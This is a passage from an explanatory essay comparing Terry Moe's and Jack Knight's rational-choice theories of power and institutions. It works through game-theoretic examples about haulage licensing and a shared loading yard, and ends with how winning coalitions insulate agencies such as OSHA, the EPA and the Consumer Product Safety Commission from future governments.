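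The rival agreement also raises the problem of which missing options to count, since we can always imagine something better than what a person has. If every missing option counted, the founders would be exercising power over the third state by failing to give it 100. A sensible limit is to count only options that would have been available if nobody had blocked them. The bill for more haulage licences counts because 60 legislators would have voted for it, but a bill with 10 supporters would not, since it would have failed even if the chairman had allowed a vote.

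A loss also doesn't show that anyone did wrong. If the police catch the robber and return the wallet, he is worse off than he was an hour earlier. They have changed his status quo by force, and most people would approve. Moe's comparison can identify who lost and who caused the loss, but we need a separate argument about whether the losers had a right to what they had.

### When both sides gain

Moe finds coercion and force easier to analyse than payments, because they leave somebody worse off. Suppose a rich country pays a poor one to accept a military base, and the poor country's payoff rises from 5 to 8. The rich country has added an option and taken none away, so economists would normally call this an exchange that benefits both.

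The payment might still involve power. Dahl defined power as the ability to get someone to do what he would not otherwise do, and the payment fits that definition. Moe adds that the base may limit what other countries can do, and that the rich country surely wants this effect. The poor country accepted the payment voluntarily, and both parties to the agreement gained. But if a neighbour now has to spend more on defence and its payoff falls from 5 to 3, it has lost because of an agreement in which it had no say.

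The relationship between legislators and an agency's staff is similar. Suppose the officials who license hauliers are glad to have their jobs but would prefer to issue more licences than the law allows. They are better off with the job than without it, but would be better off still if the law gave them more discretion. They can also limit the legislators' choices. If they report that checking each applicant takes six months when it takes two, the legislators may give up on faster licensing. Moe argues that each side can gain from the relationship while controlling some of the other's options. If this control counts as power, then power is present in the enacting coalition's cooperative agreements as well as in its treatment of outsiders.

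Moe does not settle where such cases stop being exercises of power and become ordinary trade. He refers readers to Randall Bartlett's 1989 book, *Economics and Power*, for a fuller treatment, and agrees with Bartlett that mutual gain and power often occur together.

### Power over what people want

All these comparisons take people's preferences as given. Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued in 1974 that power can also shape what people want. Pierson describes how people with influence over schools, churches, the media or think tanks can encourage beliefs that serve their own interests. There may then be no open conflict, and no complaint for a researcher to record.

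Suppose the established hauliers pay for a campaign that persuades customers that unlicensed lorries are dangerous. Customers pay 25 more for haulage but think the extra safety is worth 30. They believe they are 5 better off, so they would vote to keep the agency. If licensing does nothing for safety, they are 25 worse off. We can't detect this loss by examining their choice set, because nobody has stopped them from voting for the open market.

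Here a researcher could check the accident records, then see whether customers change their minds when they learn the facts. This kind of test is harder when power has changed people's values. If a ruling family has taught its subjects from childhood that obedience is a virtue, they may know all the facts and still not want elections. An outsider who claims they would "really" want them needs evidence, such as the views of similar people who grew up without that teaching. Otherwise he may be attributing his own values to them, which is what the pluralists accused their critics of doing.

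Moe mentions Lukes only in a note, where he allows that a definition of power might include the ability to shape values. He advises rational-choice theorists to begin with coercion and force, where it is easiest to show that someone is worse off.

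## How does Jack Knight's bargaining theory differ from Moe's?

Knight, a political scientist then at Washington University in St Louis, shared Moe's complaint about the cooperative theory, but in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book *Institutions and Social Conflict*, Knight (1992) wrote that without institutions we could not enjoy most of the benefits of acting together. He objected that a shared benefit does not explain why people end up with one rule rather than another. Drivers are safer if everyone keeps to the same side of the road, but that is no reason to choose the left rather than the right. In *The Primary Importance of Distributional Conflict*, the book's second chapter, Knight argued that an explanation must also show how an institution developed and why it took the form it did.

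Knight starts from the fact that most rules, unlike the rule about which side of the road to drive on, give some people more than others. The undsoc.org post *Rational choice institutionalism* (2016) quotes his central claim, that institutions "are the by-product of substantive conflicts over the distributions inherent in social outcomes". Each person tries to get the best result for himself, and a rule emerges from the struggle whether or not anyone meant to create one. In the fifth chapter, *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, Knight acknowledged that the standard theories also mention conflicts of interest. But they concentrate on how selfish actions produce collective benefits, while he wanted to focus on the conflict and how people resolve it.

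### Who gives way?

Suppose a large haulage firm and a small one share a loading yard with room for one lorry at a time. Under rule A the large firm loads first every morning, and under rule B the small firm does. If they can't agree on a rule, their lorries block each other at the gate. The large firm still earns something from its second yard, while the small firm earns nothing.

| Outcome | Large firm | Small firm |
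|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 6 | 3 |
| Rule B | 3 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows each firm's breakdown payoff, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Both firms prefer either rule to no agreement, so each would insist on its own rule if it expected the other to back down. Knight calls this kind of choice strategic. A firm at the gate has to guess what its rival will do, whereas a firm buying diesel can take the price as given.

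The small firm can be sure of 3 by accepting rule A. If it insists on rule B, it gets 6 if the large firm backs down and 0 if it doesn't, so insisting is worthwhile only if the large firm is at least 1/2 likely to back down. The large firm can be sure of 3 by accepting rule B. If it insists on rule A, it gets 6 with probability p, the chance that the small firm backs down, and 2 otherwise. Insisting is worthwhile when 6p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 3, or when p is at least 1/4.

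If each firm thinks the other has a 40 percent chance of backing down, the large firm will insist and the small one will give way, because a morning without agreement leaves the large firm 1 worse off than giving in would, but leaves the small firm 3 worse off. The large firm need not be more stubborn by nature or threaten anybody.

Knight and the anthropologist Jean Ensminger later applied the theory to a society of Kenyan herders. In *Changing Social Norms* (1997), they measured bargaining power by ownership of resources, because people with few or poor alternatives are more willing to accept what others demand. They added that supernatural power could also count as a resource in societies where people fear witchcraft.

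The rule that emerges may not be the one with the largest total benefit. Suppose a third rule, C, would give the large firm 5 and the small firm 7. The total would be 12, compared with 9 under rule A, but the large firm would still prefer rule A, which gives it 6. Both firms would be better off if the small firm paid the large firm 2 a day to accept rule C, but this works only if the small firm can pay and the large firm trusts it to keep paying. Knight concluded that efficiency cannot explain what rules contain, because self-interested people will not propose a rule that leaves them with less.

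### From one yard to a whole town

The game explains the outcome at one gate, but to explain a social rule, Knight also has to show how strangers come to expect the same outcome everywhere.

Suppose a town has hundreds of such yards, and every owner starts by thinking that a stranger will back down 60 percent of the time. At that estimate, both small and large owners gain by insisting, so lorries block gates all over town. After enough wasted mornings, all the owners lower their estimates. Small owners stop insisting when their estimate falls below 1/2, but large owners would continue until theirs fell below 1/4, so the small owners give way first. The large owners notice and grow more confident. Newcomers learn that large lorries load first, and this becomes the town's rule without a council vote.

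Ensminger and Knight describe the same process in general terms. People adjust their strategies when they recognise that the other side has more resources, and over time they converge on one outcome. Only a widely shared advantage can have this effect. A small owner with a fierce temper may get his way at his own yard, but strangers learn nothing about other small firms from his success.

They distinguish a norm from a habit by how people react when someone departs from it. If a small lorry loads first and the other drivers are only surprised, the order of loading is a habit, but it is a norm if they think they have a right to punish the driver, perhaps by refusing to help him with a heavy load. In their view, people with more resources are less likely to be punished, so they are freer to break old norms and start new ones.

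A norm may also arise in other ways. *Models, Interpretations, and Theories*, an earlier chapter by Knight, includes bargaining as one of three rational-choice models of institutional change. Ensminger and Knight likewise list bargaining alongside coordination and competition. Coordination works best when everyone gains equally from the possible rules, while competition can eliminate wasteful rules. Competition also makes bargaining power more equal. If the small firm could load at another yard and earn 2, it too would insist whenever it saw at least a 1/4 chance of success, and the large firm would lose its advantage.

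They concede that bargaining explains less when a norm helps and hurts the same people at different times. If every firm were the larger at some yards and the smaller at others, its owner might not care which rule the town adopted. They doubt many norms are like this.

Unequal resources make rule A more likely, but a town's history could still produce rule B. If the large owners had come to believe that small firms never back down, they would accept rule B, since 3 is better than 2, and rule B would then last for the same reason that rule A does.

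The undsoc.org post accepts Knight's case against assuming that selfish choices lead to efficient rules, but it describes rational-choice theory in general as unrealistic about what motivates people. Ensminger and Knight partly answer this objection. They rely mainly on strategic reasons to explain why people obey norms, but agree that habit is also important. If the small owners let large lorries through out of habit, the custom could survive for a while after its original cause had gone.

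### What changes when the state enforces the rule?

Knight thought informal rules were older than formal institutions and more basic to social life. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of his book, he described conventions as the base on which formal institutions rest. He turned to formal institutions in the sixth chapter, *Stability and Change*. No outsider enforces an informal rule, so it works only as long as people find it in their interest to follow it. If too many of them would gain by ignoring or changing it, it becomes unstable.

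According to that chapter, people create formal rules to stabilise informal ones, to change them, or to govern dealings that no informal rule covers yet. The most important formal rules are those for making collective decisions. An outside body punishes people who break a formal rule, which brings law and the state into the theory.

In the loading yard example, a better alternative for the small firm would reverse the result. Suppose the small firm finds another yard where it can earn 4. It will no longer accept rule A, which gives it 3. The large firm must then concede rule B, under which it gets 3, because it would get only 2 alone.

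Now suppose the large firms persuade the town council to make rule A law. Everyone must load at the shared yards, and the fine for loading elsewhere is 5 a day. Leaving is now worth 4 − 5 = −1 to the small firm, so it stays and accepts 3. It is 1 worse off than it would have been at the other yard without the fine, and 3 worse off than under rule B.

The council could also use a fine to help both firms, for example by stopping occasional queue-jumping that would otherwise lead to more blocked gates. But the large firms no longer need the small firm's agreement to get rule A, because a majority of councillors can now impose it. Moe's theory starts from this situation.

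### Are Moe's two criticisms fair?

Moe credits Knight with the first systematic challenge to the basic analysis of rational choice, and calls his work "admirably ambitious". But he thinks it is a poor starting point for reforming the theory. Knight concentrates on informal social institutions and pays little attention to the formal ones that make up the state. More important to Moe, the people in Knight's bargains almost always struggle over how to divide gains, so nobody loses. Moe doubts that a framework built to explain how people voluntarily divide gains can explain how winners impose losses on people who never agreed to them.

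The first criticism is right about the book's emphasis. Knight devotes two chapters to the spontaneous emergence of institutions before he reaches formal ones, and the chapter on formal institutions takes up only 38 of the book's 234 pages. But that chapter covers the state, and it treats the rules for collective decisions as the most important of all. The order of the chapters also follows from Knight's theory, since he thinks people design formal rules on top of informal ones. Moe can start with a legislature because he takes the rules for passing laws as given. Knight's approach at least raises the question of where such rules come from.

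On the second criticism, the loading game fits Moe's description. Rule A gives the small firm less than it wants, but its payoff of 3 is better than the 0 it would get without an agreement. *Testing Rational Choice Theories of Institutional Change* separates two versions of the conflict theory that it associates with Knight and the economist Gary Libecap. In the weaker version, powerful people gain more than others when institutions change, while in the stronger version they gain at the expense of the less powerful. Moe's complaint is, in effect, that Knight's analysis supports only the weaker version. That version is also harder to distinguish from the cooperative theory. A move from no agreement to rule A makes both firms richer and favours the stronger one, as both theories would predict.

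Ensminger and Knight's study of the Galole Orma, cattle herders in north-eastern Kenya, comes closer to the stronger version. The Orma traditionally shared their pasture. In the late 1940s some families began to settle around the village of Wayu, while others remained nomadic. The settled families kept milking herds near their homes, and when grazing became scarce, nomads could bring in their animals and leave too little for the dry season. In the early 1960s the village elders closed a small area to outside herds during the wet season. They and their successors gradually extended the ban, and by 1985 it covered all the grazing within a day's walk of the centre, all year.

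A nomad could still use the pasture if he settled, but settlers' milk yields fell by at least half, and their cattle became less fertile and less robust. Settlers also had to send some of their children to school and contribute to local fund-raising. Nomads who had once grazed the land freely now had to accept these losses and obligations or stay away. The settled families had taken away the old status quo, as the robber did in Moe's example.

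At first the elders simply asked trespassers to leave, and nearly all did. By the mid-1980s the local chief, a government employee, commonly used his police against trespassers, who typically received a warning or a short detention and a fine. The settled share of the population had risen from about one-third in 1980 to two-thirds in 1987. The government also had its own reason to help, because villages were easier to administer and police than nomadic camps. Ensminger and Knight write that the nomads were "clear losers", and that help from the state reduced the majority's need for costly threats and offers.

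A majority thus used the state to impose a loss on a minority, much as Moe would expect, but Ensminger and Knight count the case as bargaining. They use the word for everything from haggling to physical violence and warfare, as long as interests conflict and the side with more bargaining power tends to win. This definition includes coercion, so Moe cannot fault bargaining theory for leaving it out, but he could still object that the definition is too broad to show whether the losers had any chance to keep what they had, which is what he wants to study.

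The Orma study also gives some support to his first criticism. The Kenyan state took large areas of Orma land for game reserves, irrigation schemes and ranches. Ensminger and Knight set these seizures aside as orders from above, and study how the Orma changed their own rules in response. But they acknowledge that the seizures helped cause the population pressure behind those changes. The seizures were a clearer use of public authority than the grazing ban, and they shaped the conditions in which the Orma bargained with one another.

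### Can a bargaining model include threats?

The mathematics of bargaining allows a party to end up worse off than before. Suppose the large firm threatens to wreck the small firm's lorry, a loss of 4, unless the small firm pays it 1 and stays away from the yard. The small firm's breakdown payoff falls from 0 to −4, so it pays and ends up with −1. As in the robbery, paying leaves the victim better off than refusing would (here by 3) but worse off than before the threat (by 1).

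A threat can also affect the bargain without causing such a loss. Suppose the large firm makes the same threat but demands only that the small firm accept rule A. The small firm would now insist on rule B only if it saw at least a 7/10 chance that the large firm would back down, up from 1/2 without the threat. It accepts rule A sooner and gets 3, more than the 0 it had without an agreement. The threat is still coercive, because the small firm gives way partly to save its lorry, and without the threat it might have held out for rule B and got 6.

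Moe's second criticism therefore applies more to the bargains Knight usually analyses than to bargaining theory itself. A model can include coercion if the modeller asks how the breakdown payoffs came about, but Knight usually starts with some people already owning more than others. Suppose the small firm has only one yard because the large firm seized its other yard last year. If the model begins after the seizure, the small firm gains from rule A, but if it begins before, the firm loses a yard and then has to bargain without it. Asking what people could have done before the powerful acted, as Moe does, helps to bring this earlier coercion into the analysis. Knight can include it without giving up his account of bargaining.

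### Where the two theories still differ

The theories overlap most when the state enforces a rule. They differ more clearly over the cases each treats as typical:

| | Knight | Moe |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Resources that make failure less costly | Control of public authority |
| Enforcement | Expectations and informal punishment, with the state added for formal rules | The state |
| Can losers refuse? | Yes, but refusing usually costs them more than it costs the strong | Only by accepting punishment or leaving the country |
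| What makes institutions last? | People do best by following the rule while others follow it | Supporters can block a new law |

The same group often has more than one source of power. The large hauliers' money gives them an advantage at the gate, and they can also spend it on campaign contributions. But in Moe's theory the winners may be poor. Ten thousand small hauliers with enough votes could elect a council that adopts rule B, even though each of them would give way in a private bargain. Winning public authority can therefore reverse private inequality as well as reinforce it.

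The theories also differ on what happens when the balance of power changes. Suppose the small firms all acquire second yards. They will start to insist on loading first, and the old custom may break down one yard at a time. A licensing agency need not weaken in the same way when the hauliers who created it lose influence. Moe points out that an American agency survives until somebody passes a law against it, and opponents can block such a law at many stages, known as veto points. On his account, the agency can survive the collapse of its founders' agreement because a smaller coalition than the one that created it, perhaps made up of quite different people, can protect it.

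In Knight's theory, the state also enforces formal institutions, so this contrast is sharpest between an informal custom and a law. To apply either theory to a law, we would look at who can change it and what they would gain.

### When the powerful refuse to bargain

If rule C produces more than rule A, the firms seem to be wasting an opportunity. Acemoglu explained such puzzles by arguing that people with political power cannot make binding promises. Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, connect this difficulty to unequal bargaining power. They analyse two parties who can negotiate over one issue and then another, when a deal on the first may change their bargaining power on the second.

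Their main example is land in poor villages, such as those in India. A few landlords own most of the land, and the other villagers depend on them for work and credit. Large farms tend to be less productive than small ones, so dividing the land could raise output. But villagers with their own land could also bargain harder over wages and loans.

Suppose a landlord gets 7 a year from the land and the villagers get 1. He also gets 15 from employing them and lending to them, and they get 2. A reform would raise the total from land to 10 and the total from work and credit to 20. In the model, each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus half of what remains. After the reform, both sides would get the same amount if they failed to agree on wages and loans, so they would split the 20 equally.

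| | Landlord | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| After it, with the best land deal the landlord could get | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Even if the villagers let the landlord keep all 10 from the land, he would have only 20, 2 less than he has now. He therefore refuses to negotiate, although the village as a whole would gain 5. In general, when the reform makes the two sides equal in the second negotiation, the landlord refuses if his present income is more than L + W/2, where L is the total from land after the reform and W is the total from work and credit.

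If the landlord had started with 18 and the villagers with 7, the same reform could have left both sides better off. Busch and Muthoo conclude that inefficient institutions are more likely to persist when bargaining power is very unequal. Reform is more likely when the gains are larger. If the land produced 13 after the reform, the landlord could get as much as 23 and would be willing to negotiate.

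The landlord could agree to the reform if the villagers could either commit to accepting low wages afterward or pay him in advance. But nobody could hold them to a promise about wages, and they are poor and cannot borrow enough to pay in advance. The result also depends on the reform changing the balance of power over wages and loans. If that balance stayed the same, the two sides would agree to the reform however unequal they were at the start. Inequality alone is therefore not enough to preserve a wasteful institution.

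The amounts involved can be very small. In a second example, two firms could raise their combined profits from 0.1172 to 0.1201 by sharing research. The firm with lower costs refuses because sharing would cut its own profit by about 0.06 percent at best, and the law prevents the other firm from compensating it out of later profits. Busch and Muthoo calculate these results from a model and do not test the theory with data on villages or firms. They show that Knight's claim about efficiency can hold even when both sides know all the relevant facts.

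In this model, the reform needs the landlord's consent, so he can stop it. If the villagers' allies won a majority in the legislature, they could divide the land by law and pay him nothing. He would then be one of Moe's outsiders, worse off because of an institution that made the village as a whole richer. He would have good reason to help elect a government that would return his land.

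## Why do winners protect their institutions from future governments?

If the next government sided with the landlord, the villagers could lose his land as lawfully as they gained it. Moe thinks that every group that uses public authority faces this danger. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001), he wrote that a winning group can impose whatever structure it likes, "but it does not own what it creates". An agency belongs to whoever holds office. If the group's opponents take over, they will have "every legal right to destroy or undermine" it.

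A haulier can sell his lorries when he retires or leave them to his children, and a court will stop a rival from taking them. He has no such right to the licensing agency that he and his colleagues persuaded the legislature to create.

Moe calls this danger political uncertainty, meaning doubt about who will hold public authority in future. As de Figueiredo notes, Alexander Hamilton had already observed in the *Federalist Papers* that new officeholders often undo their predecessors' work to prove their own worth. Moe's contribution was to use this danger to explain why government agencies take the forms they do.

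Moe set out the argument in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", a chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?* (1989). He argued against a tradition in public administration which held that elected officials should set policy, that administrators should carry it out impartially, and that government offices should copy well-run private ones. Moe wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum). The groups that ask for an agency also have to think about what their opponents could do with it.

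### What protection is worth

Say the licensing agency is worth 10 to the hauliers in each four-year term if its head is free to run it as they want. Rules that protect it from a hostile government would also make it slower and clumsier, reducing its value to 7. The hauliers' allies hold office now but face an election at the end of the term. If those allies lose, the new government will run an unprotected agency against the hauliers' wishes, making it worth nothing to them.

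Over two terms, a protected agency is worth 14. An unprotected one is worth 10 in the first term and, if q is the chance of losing the election, an average of 10(1 − q) in the second. Protection is worthwhile if 14 is more than 20 − 10q, which is true when q is above 60 percent. If the agency would last four terms and that one election decided who controlled it for the last three, protection would be worthwhile if 28 were more than 40 − 30q, which is true when q is above 40 percent. Groups that expect to need an agency for longer should therefore accept more inefficiency to protect it.

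An agency can therefore look badly designed in any given year and still suit its designers. The example also shows that the chance of losing is different from doubt about who will win. Hauliers who are certain to lose have no doubt about the outcome, but they gain the most from protection. Moe's term covers both, and later formal models separated them.

### Six protective devices

Opponents need a new law to abolish an American agency, but a new president can change what it does without one. Presidents can issue orders, reorganise departments, propose budgets, and appoint and remove officials (Lewis, 2004, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*). The hauliers might keep their agency but find that its new head gives a licence to anyone who asks. Most of Moe's devices help to prevent this kind of takeover.

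A group can write its policy into the law in detail. The haulage law might allow only 500 new licences a year, so a hostile head who issued 5,000 would be breaking it. But the same limit can hurt the hauliers when circumstances change. If a boom leaves them short of subcontractors and they want 800 new licences, even a friendly head can't issue them. The hauliers would have to ask the legislature to amend the law, which would give their opponents a chance to rewrite the rest of it.

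The law can also fix the procedure for making decisions. It might require the agency to publish its evidence, hold a hearing, wait for comments and give written reasons. If changing a licensing rule takes three years, an official who serves for four can complete only one change. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had already explained how procedures control an agency's staff. As de Figueiredo points out, Moe added that the same procedures restrict later politicians. But the founders' friends have to follow the procedures too, so when an unlicensed competitor finds a loophole, the agency will need three years to close it.

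Moe expects groups to favour professional staff because professionals "protect their own autonomy and resist political interference" (quoted in Wikisum). A group can strengthen this effect by keeping political appointees few and weak. It also wants professionals because it cannot watch everything the staff do, and people with professional training behave more predictably. But professionals also resist the group that wanted them. An economist who stands up to a hostile minister may study the accident records, conclude that licensing doesn't make roads safer, and publish the result. Relying on professionals also conflicts with writing a detailed mandate, because staff have little use for professional judgment when the law lets them decide almost nothing. We might expect a group to rely more on professionals when it trusts the staff more than it trusts future politicians.

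Winners can also limit political oversight. The hauliers could oppose any provision that would let politicians inspect the agency or intervene in its work. Lewis finds limits on presidents in American law, including fixed terms for an agency's leaders, caps on how many may belong to one party, and exemptions from the White House's normal budget review. Such limits make it harder for a hostile president to replace the agency's leaders or cut its funds. They also leave the hauliers' own allies with less information and influence.

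Moe thinks legislators are often willing to give up oversight because they have little use for it. Legislators who can control an agency will hear from both sides in every dispute about it, and controlling it well takes time they could spend on other things. According to Moe, they place more value on "particularized control", such as being able to help a firm in their district with its licence.

A group can also choose where in the government to put the agency. The hauliers would like a department whose officials already sympathise with them, or a body outside the departments. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission should regulate the nation's waterways. The commission was independent of the president, and Truman said that "transportation should be no political football". Lewis comments that Truman would not have needed to keep waterways away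 from presidents if he had been certain they would all share his views. But an independent body is harder to coordinate with related departments, and a president who agrees with its founders has less power to help them.

Finally, the law can give courts a larger role. If a hostile head ignores the limit of 500 licences, the hauliers can sue, and federal judges don't lose their jobs when the government changes. But a rejected applicant may also be able to sue and could delay a decision for years. Staff who expect to defend every refusal before a judge will also spend more time on paperwork and less on inspecting lorries.

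### Concessions to opponents

Moe says political compromise is another reason agencies are badly designed. A winning group usually lacks the votes to pass a law alone, so its opponents can demand changes. This need to compromise now is separate from the group's fear of what opponents may do later, which leads it to protect the agency.

Suppose unions want a strong workplace safety agency and employers want none. Of 100 legislators, 45 support the unions, 40 oppose any agency, and 15 want some kind of law but will listen to the employers' objections.

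| Outcome | Unions | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| No agency | 0 | 0 |
| Weak agency | +4 | −4 |
| Strong agency | +10 | −10 |

The employers cannot stop the law, because the 15 will vote for something. But they can persuade the 15 to insist on a weak agency, which the unions will accept because 4 is better than nothing. The employers helped to design the agency but would still prefer that it did not exist, much like the third state that joined a trade body it would rather not have had.

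In Moe's account, opponents are "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy" and ask for arrangements that stop an agency from working well. They want politicians to be able to intervene in its decisions and direct its staff. They also want the right to present evidence, appeal and delay, and they want the agency to justify its decisions with supposedly objective studies of the consequences.

Founders want less oversight and opponents want more, but both may ask for hearings and appeals. Unions may want a hearing before the agency can weaken a safety standard, while employers want one before it can introduce a standard. A single clause may satisfy both sides. A scholar can't tell from its wording whether the founders wanted protection or the opponents wanted delay, and has to look for records of who proposed it and who resisted it.

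Compromise also limits how much winners can impose, but outsiders differ in how well they can defend themselves, even when none of them wanted the agency. Employers with allies in the legislature reduce their loss from 10 to 4. Small firms that belong to no lobby may bear the cost of the new rules without anyone bargaining on their behalf.

### Keeping gains or making promises

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast attributed many of the same devices to insiders' distrust of one another, which can exist even if nobody expects to lose office. In Lewis's summary, this distrust can stop the House, the Senate and the president from agreeing on a policy that all three prefer to the present one, and the president is the hardest of the three to trust.

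Suppose the present policy is worth 0 to the president and to each chamber of Congress, and a new policy would be worth 5 to each. Once the new policy is law, the president could direct the agency so that he gets 8 and each chamber gets −1. Congress foresees this and refuses to pass the law. If fixed procedures prevent the president from redirecting the agency but make the policy worth 1 less to everyone, each gets 4. The president therefore has reason to accept limits on his own power, since without them he would get 0.

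In this account, everyone whose power the procedures limit also gains from them. In Moe's account, the procedures protect the winners' gains by limiting future officeholders, who never agreed to the procedures and may have been elected to change the policy. According to Wikisum, Moe argued against the three scholars' earlier work in another chapter, written in 1990.

The theories make different predictions. If the president and the members of the House and Senate all knew they would stay in office for thirty years, they would still need procedures to trust one another, but Moe's reason for insulating an agency would disappear. If one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and its leaders agreed on everything, they would have little need to reassure one another but would still want to protect the agency if they expected to lose the next election.

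A coalition may have both reasons, as Horn's legislators do when they protect an agency from later governments to make their promise to the hauliers more valuable. This overlap makes the theories hard to test by looking at laws alone.

### Who built what into three agencies?

Moe applied his argument to three agencies created between 1970 and 1972 to regulate consumer products, workplaces and pollution. They came out of a wave of laws that scholars called the new social regulation. Moe thought the agencies' unusual designs reflected fights between business and new groups that had gained political power, not any theory of good government.

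Consumer advocates won the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. Congress gave it five members with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and barred presidents from removing them over policy (although President Trump dismissed three in 2025). The law also set tight deadlines for making rules, but the commission had to rely on offers from outside groups to develop safety standards.

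According to Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984), the commission promised to begin work on 40 standards in 1975 and later planned to issue 100 between 1977 and 1982, but by 1978 it had issued three. Congress relaxed the deadlines and the reliance on outside offers in 1978, then added new obstacles in 1981, including an extra notice at the start of the process.

Wikisum quotes Moe's conclusion that the commission's structure was "a means of political attack and defense". The deadlines look like the work of supporters who feared the commission might do too little. Letting outsiders offer to draft standards would have suited manufacturers, who had the engineers to do it. Consumer groups could make offers too, so both sides may have seen an advantage in the arrangement. The changes of 1978 and 1981 fit Moe's view that the struggle over an agency's structure never ends. He also thought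 the first choices normally last longest and matter most, but Congress relaxed one of the commission's original requirements after only six years.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was a victory for unions. The 1970 Act that established it was meant to assure "safe and healthful working conditions" (quoted in Huber 2009). Moe says the unions responded to political uncertainty with "agency-forcing mechanisms", rules that oblige an agency to act even if its leaders would prefer not to. Under the Act, for example, officials must inspect a workplace if a worker reports a serious danger and they find reasonable grounds for the complaint. An administration friendly to employers cannot lawfully ignore such complaints, but an administration friendly to unions must also send inspectors to answer them, even when it might find worse dangers elsewhere.

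Moe argues that employers used political compromise to obtain "ingeniously fragmented" arrangements. The Labor Department sets and enforces the standards, a research institute in another department studies hazards, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals. Huber notes that OSHA also shares enforcement with the states. An employer who dislikes a standard can therefore dispute the science, appeal against a fine, or lobby a state government.

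Some observers had expected OSHA to shift power from employers to workers. *Liberalism at Work* (Noble 1986) examined why it did not. Moe's account of OSHA's design is one possible answer, but critics also blamed continuing political opposition and the agency's method of regulating through detailed standards and fines. OSHA faced all these problems at once, so we cannot tell from its record how much of the trouble came from its design.

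In the third case, President Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 by combining offices from several parts of the government. Congress then passed detailed air and water laws for it to enforce, which set deadlines and gave citizens a right to sue. Presidents added their own controls. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies, including the EPA, to compare the costs and benefits of major rules and submit those rules for White House review.

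Moe expects presidents to behave differently from legislators because the public holds presidents responsible for how well the government works, and because they care about their place in history. He expects them to be less open to special interests and to want a bureaucracy they can direct from the centre. At the EPA, this difference produced what he called "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy". Environmental groups could use the deadlines and lawsuits to make the agency act, while the White House could use its review to slow the agency's rules.

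Independence can protect an agency from a president's order but still leave it exposed to Congress. Reagan's order did not apply to independent commissions, so it did not cover the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But a law that Congress passed the same year required the commission to weigh costs and benefits too.

The three cases support Moe's claim that groups fight over structure as well as policy, but they provide less evidence about political uncertainty. All three agencies regulated businesses that had the means to resist, and all began under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Unions and consumer advocates had good reason to fear a hostile administration because a Republican was already in the White House. To find out whether that fear explains the protective devices, we would need to compare these agencies with others whose founders felt secure.

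### What if the next majority can simply repeal the law?

Lewis raises a problem for both Moe and his rivals. If the opponents that a coalition fears do win an election, why would they not repeal the protective clauses along with everything else?

Moe's answer depends on veto points. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to a new law, so the hauliers' allies could block a repeal by holding any one of them. If opponents of the licensing agency had an even chance of winning each, and the three results were independent, they would win all three only one time in eight. In practice, a party that wins one contest tends to do well in the others, so their chance would be higher than this, but still lower than the chance of winning a single contest.

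*The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (Moe and Caldwell 1994) compared the American system with parliamentary government. Where one party controls parliament and therefore the executive, a new majority can easily repeal its predecessor's laws. Opponents with an even chance of winning the election have an even chance of being able to abolish the agency. Moe and Caldwell thought that in the American system, by contrast, anything embedded in law was "virtually guaranteed" to survive. The early changes to the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggest that this is too strong if it includes an agency's procedures as well as its existence.

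In the earlier example, protection reduced the agency's value to the hauliers from 10 to 7 a term but saved the agency if their allies lost power. If the new government can repeal the protective rules as easily as it can replace the agency's head, the hauliers give up 3 a term and get nothing in return. They are then better off with an unprotected agency, however likely their allies are to lose. Moe and Caldwell therefore expected formal protection to be far less useful in a parliamentary system.

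Veto points also force an agency's founders to compromise. The hauliers needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president to create their agency, and opponents could demand concessions at each stage. A parliamentary majority can refuse such concessions. The same constitutional rules help to explain both of Moe's reasons for ineffective agencies, and he concluded in 1989 that reformers should look to the country's basic political institutions instead of blaming the bureaucracy. However, a parliamentary majority that can create a more effective agency can also impose it more easily on the losers.

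The contrast is clearest when two parties alternate in power, the case Lewis specifies. If several parties share office, one of them may block a repeal, and formal protection becomes more useful again.

Winners in a two-party parliament still want their gains to last, so they use other methods. According to Lewis's summary of Moe and Caldwell, they may provide the benefits early, spread them widely, or organise the people who receive them. A government friendly to the hauliers could pay them a large subsidy in its first year, which its successors would find hard to recover. It could extend cheap licences to thousands of farmers who carry their own produce, so that abolishing the scheme would anger more voters. It could also help owner-drivers form an association to campaign against abolition. A later government could still legally end licensing, but it would risk losing those people's votes.

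## Do secure winners behave differently from insecure ones?

Protective devices burden their designers every year, so a group that expects to stay in power may see no point in them. De Figueiredo, a political scientist at Berkeley, based his objection to Moe on this. He agreed that fear of successors can lead winners to design clumsy agencies, but complained that Moe treated political uncertainty as a fixed condition of democratic life when it varies a great deal. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, while power in the United States has frequently shifted between allies of business and allies of labour.

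De Figueiredo also thought Moe had chosen convenient examples. Moe used the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to show the effects of uncertainty. Environmentalists and consumer advocates had rarely held power before and could expect to lose it soon, so they had good reason to lock in what they had won. Moe did not ask what big business, the usual winner, would do when it got to design an agency. The two sides were more evenly matched at OSHA, but de Figueiredo read that case as Moe's example of compromise. That was slightly unfair, since Moe also used uncertainty to explain the rules that force OSHA to act.

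### When is it worth sparing a rival's programme?

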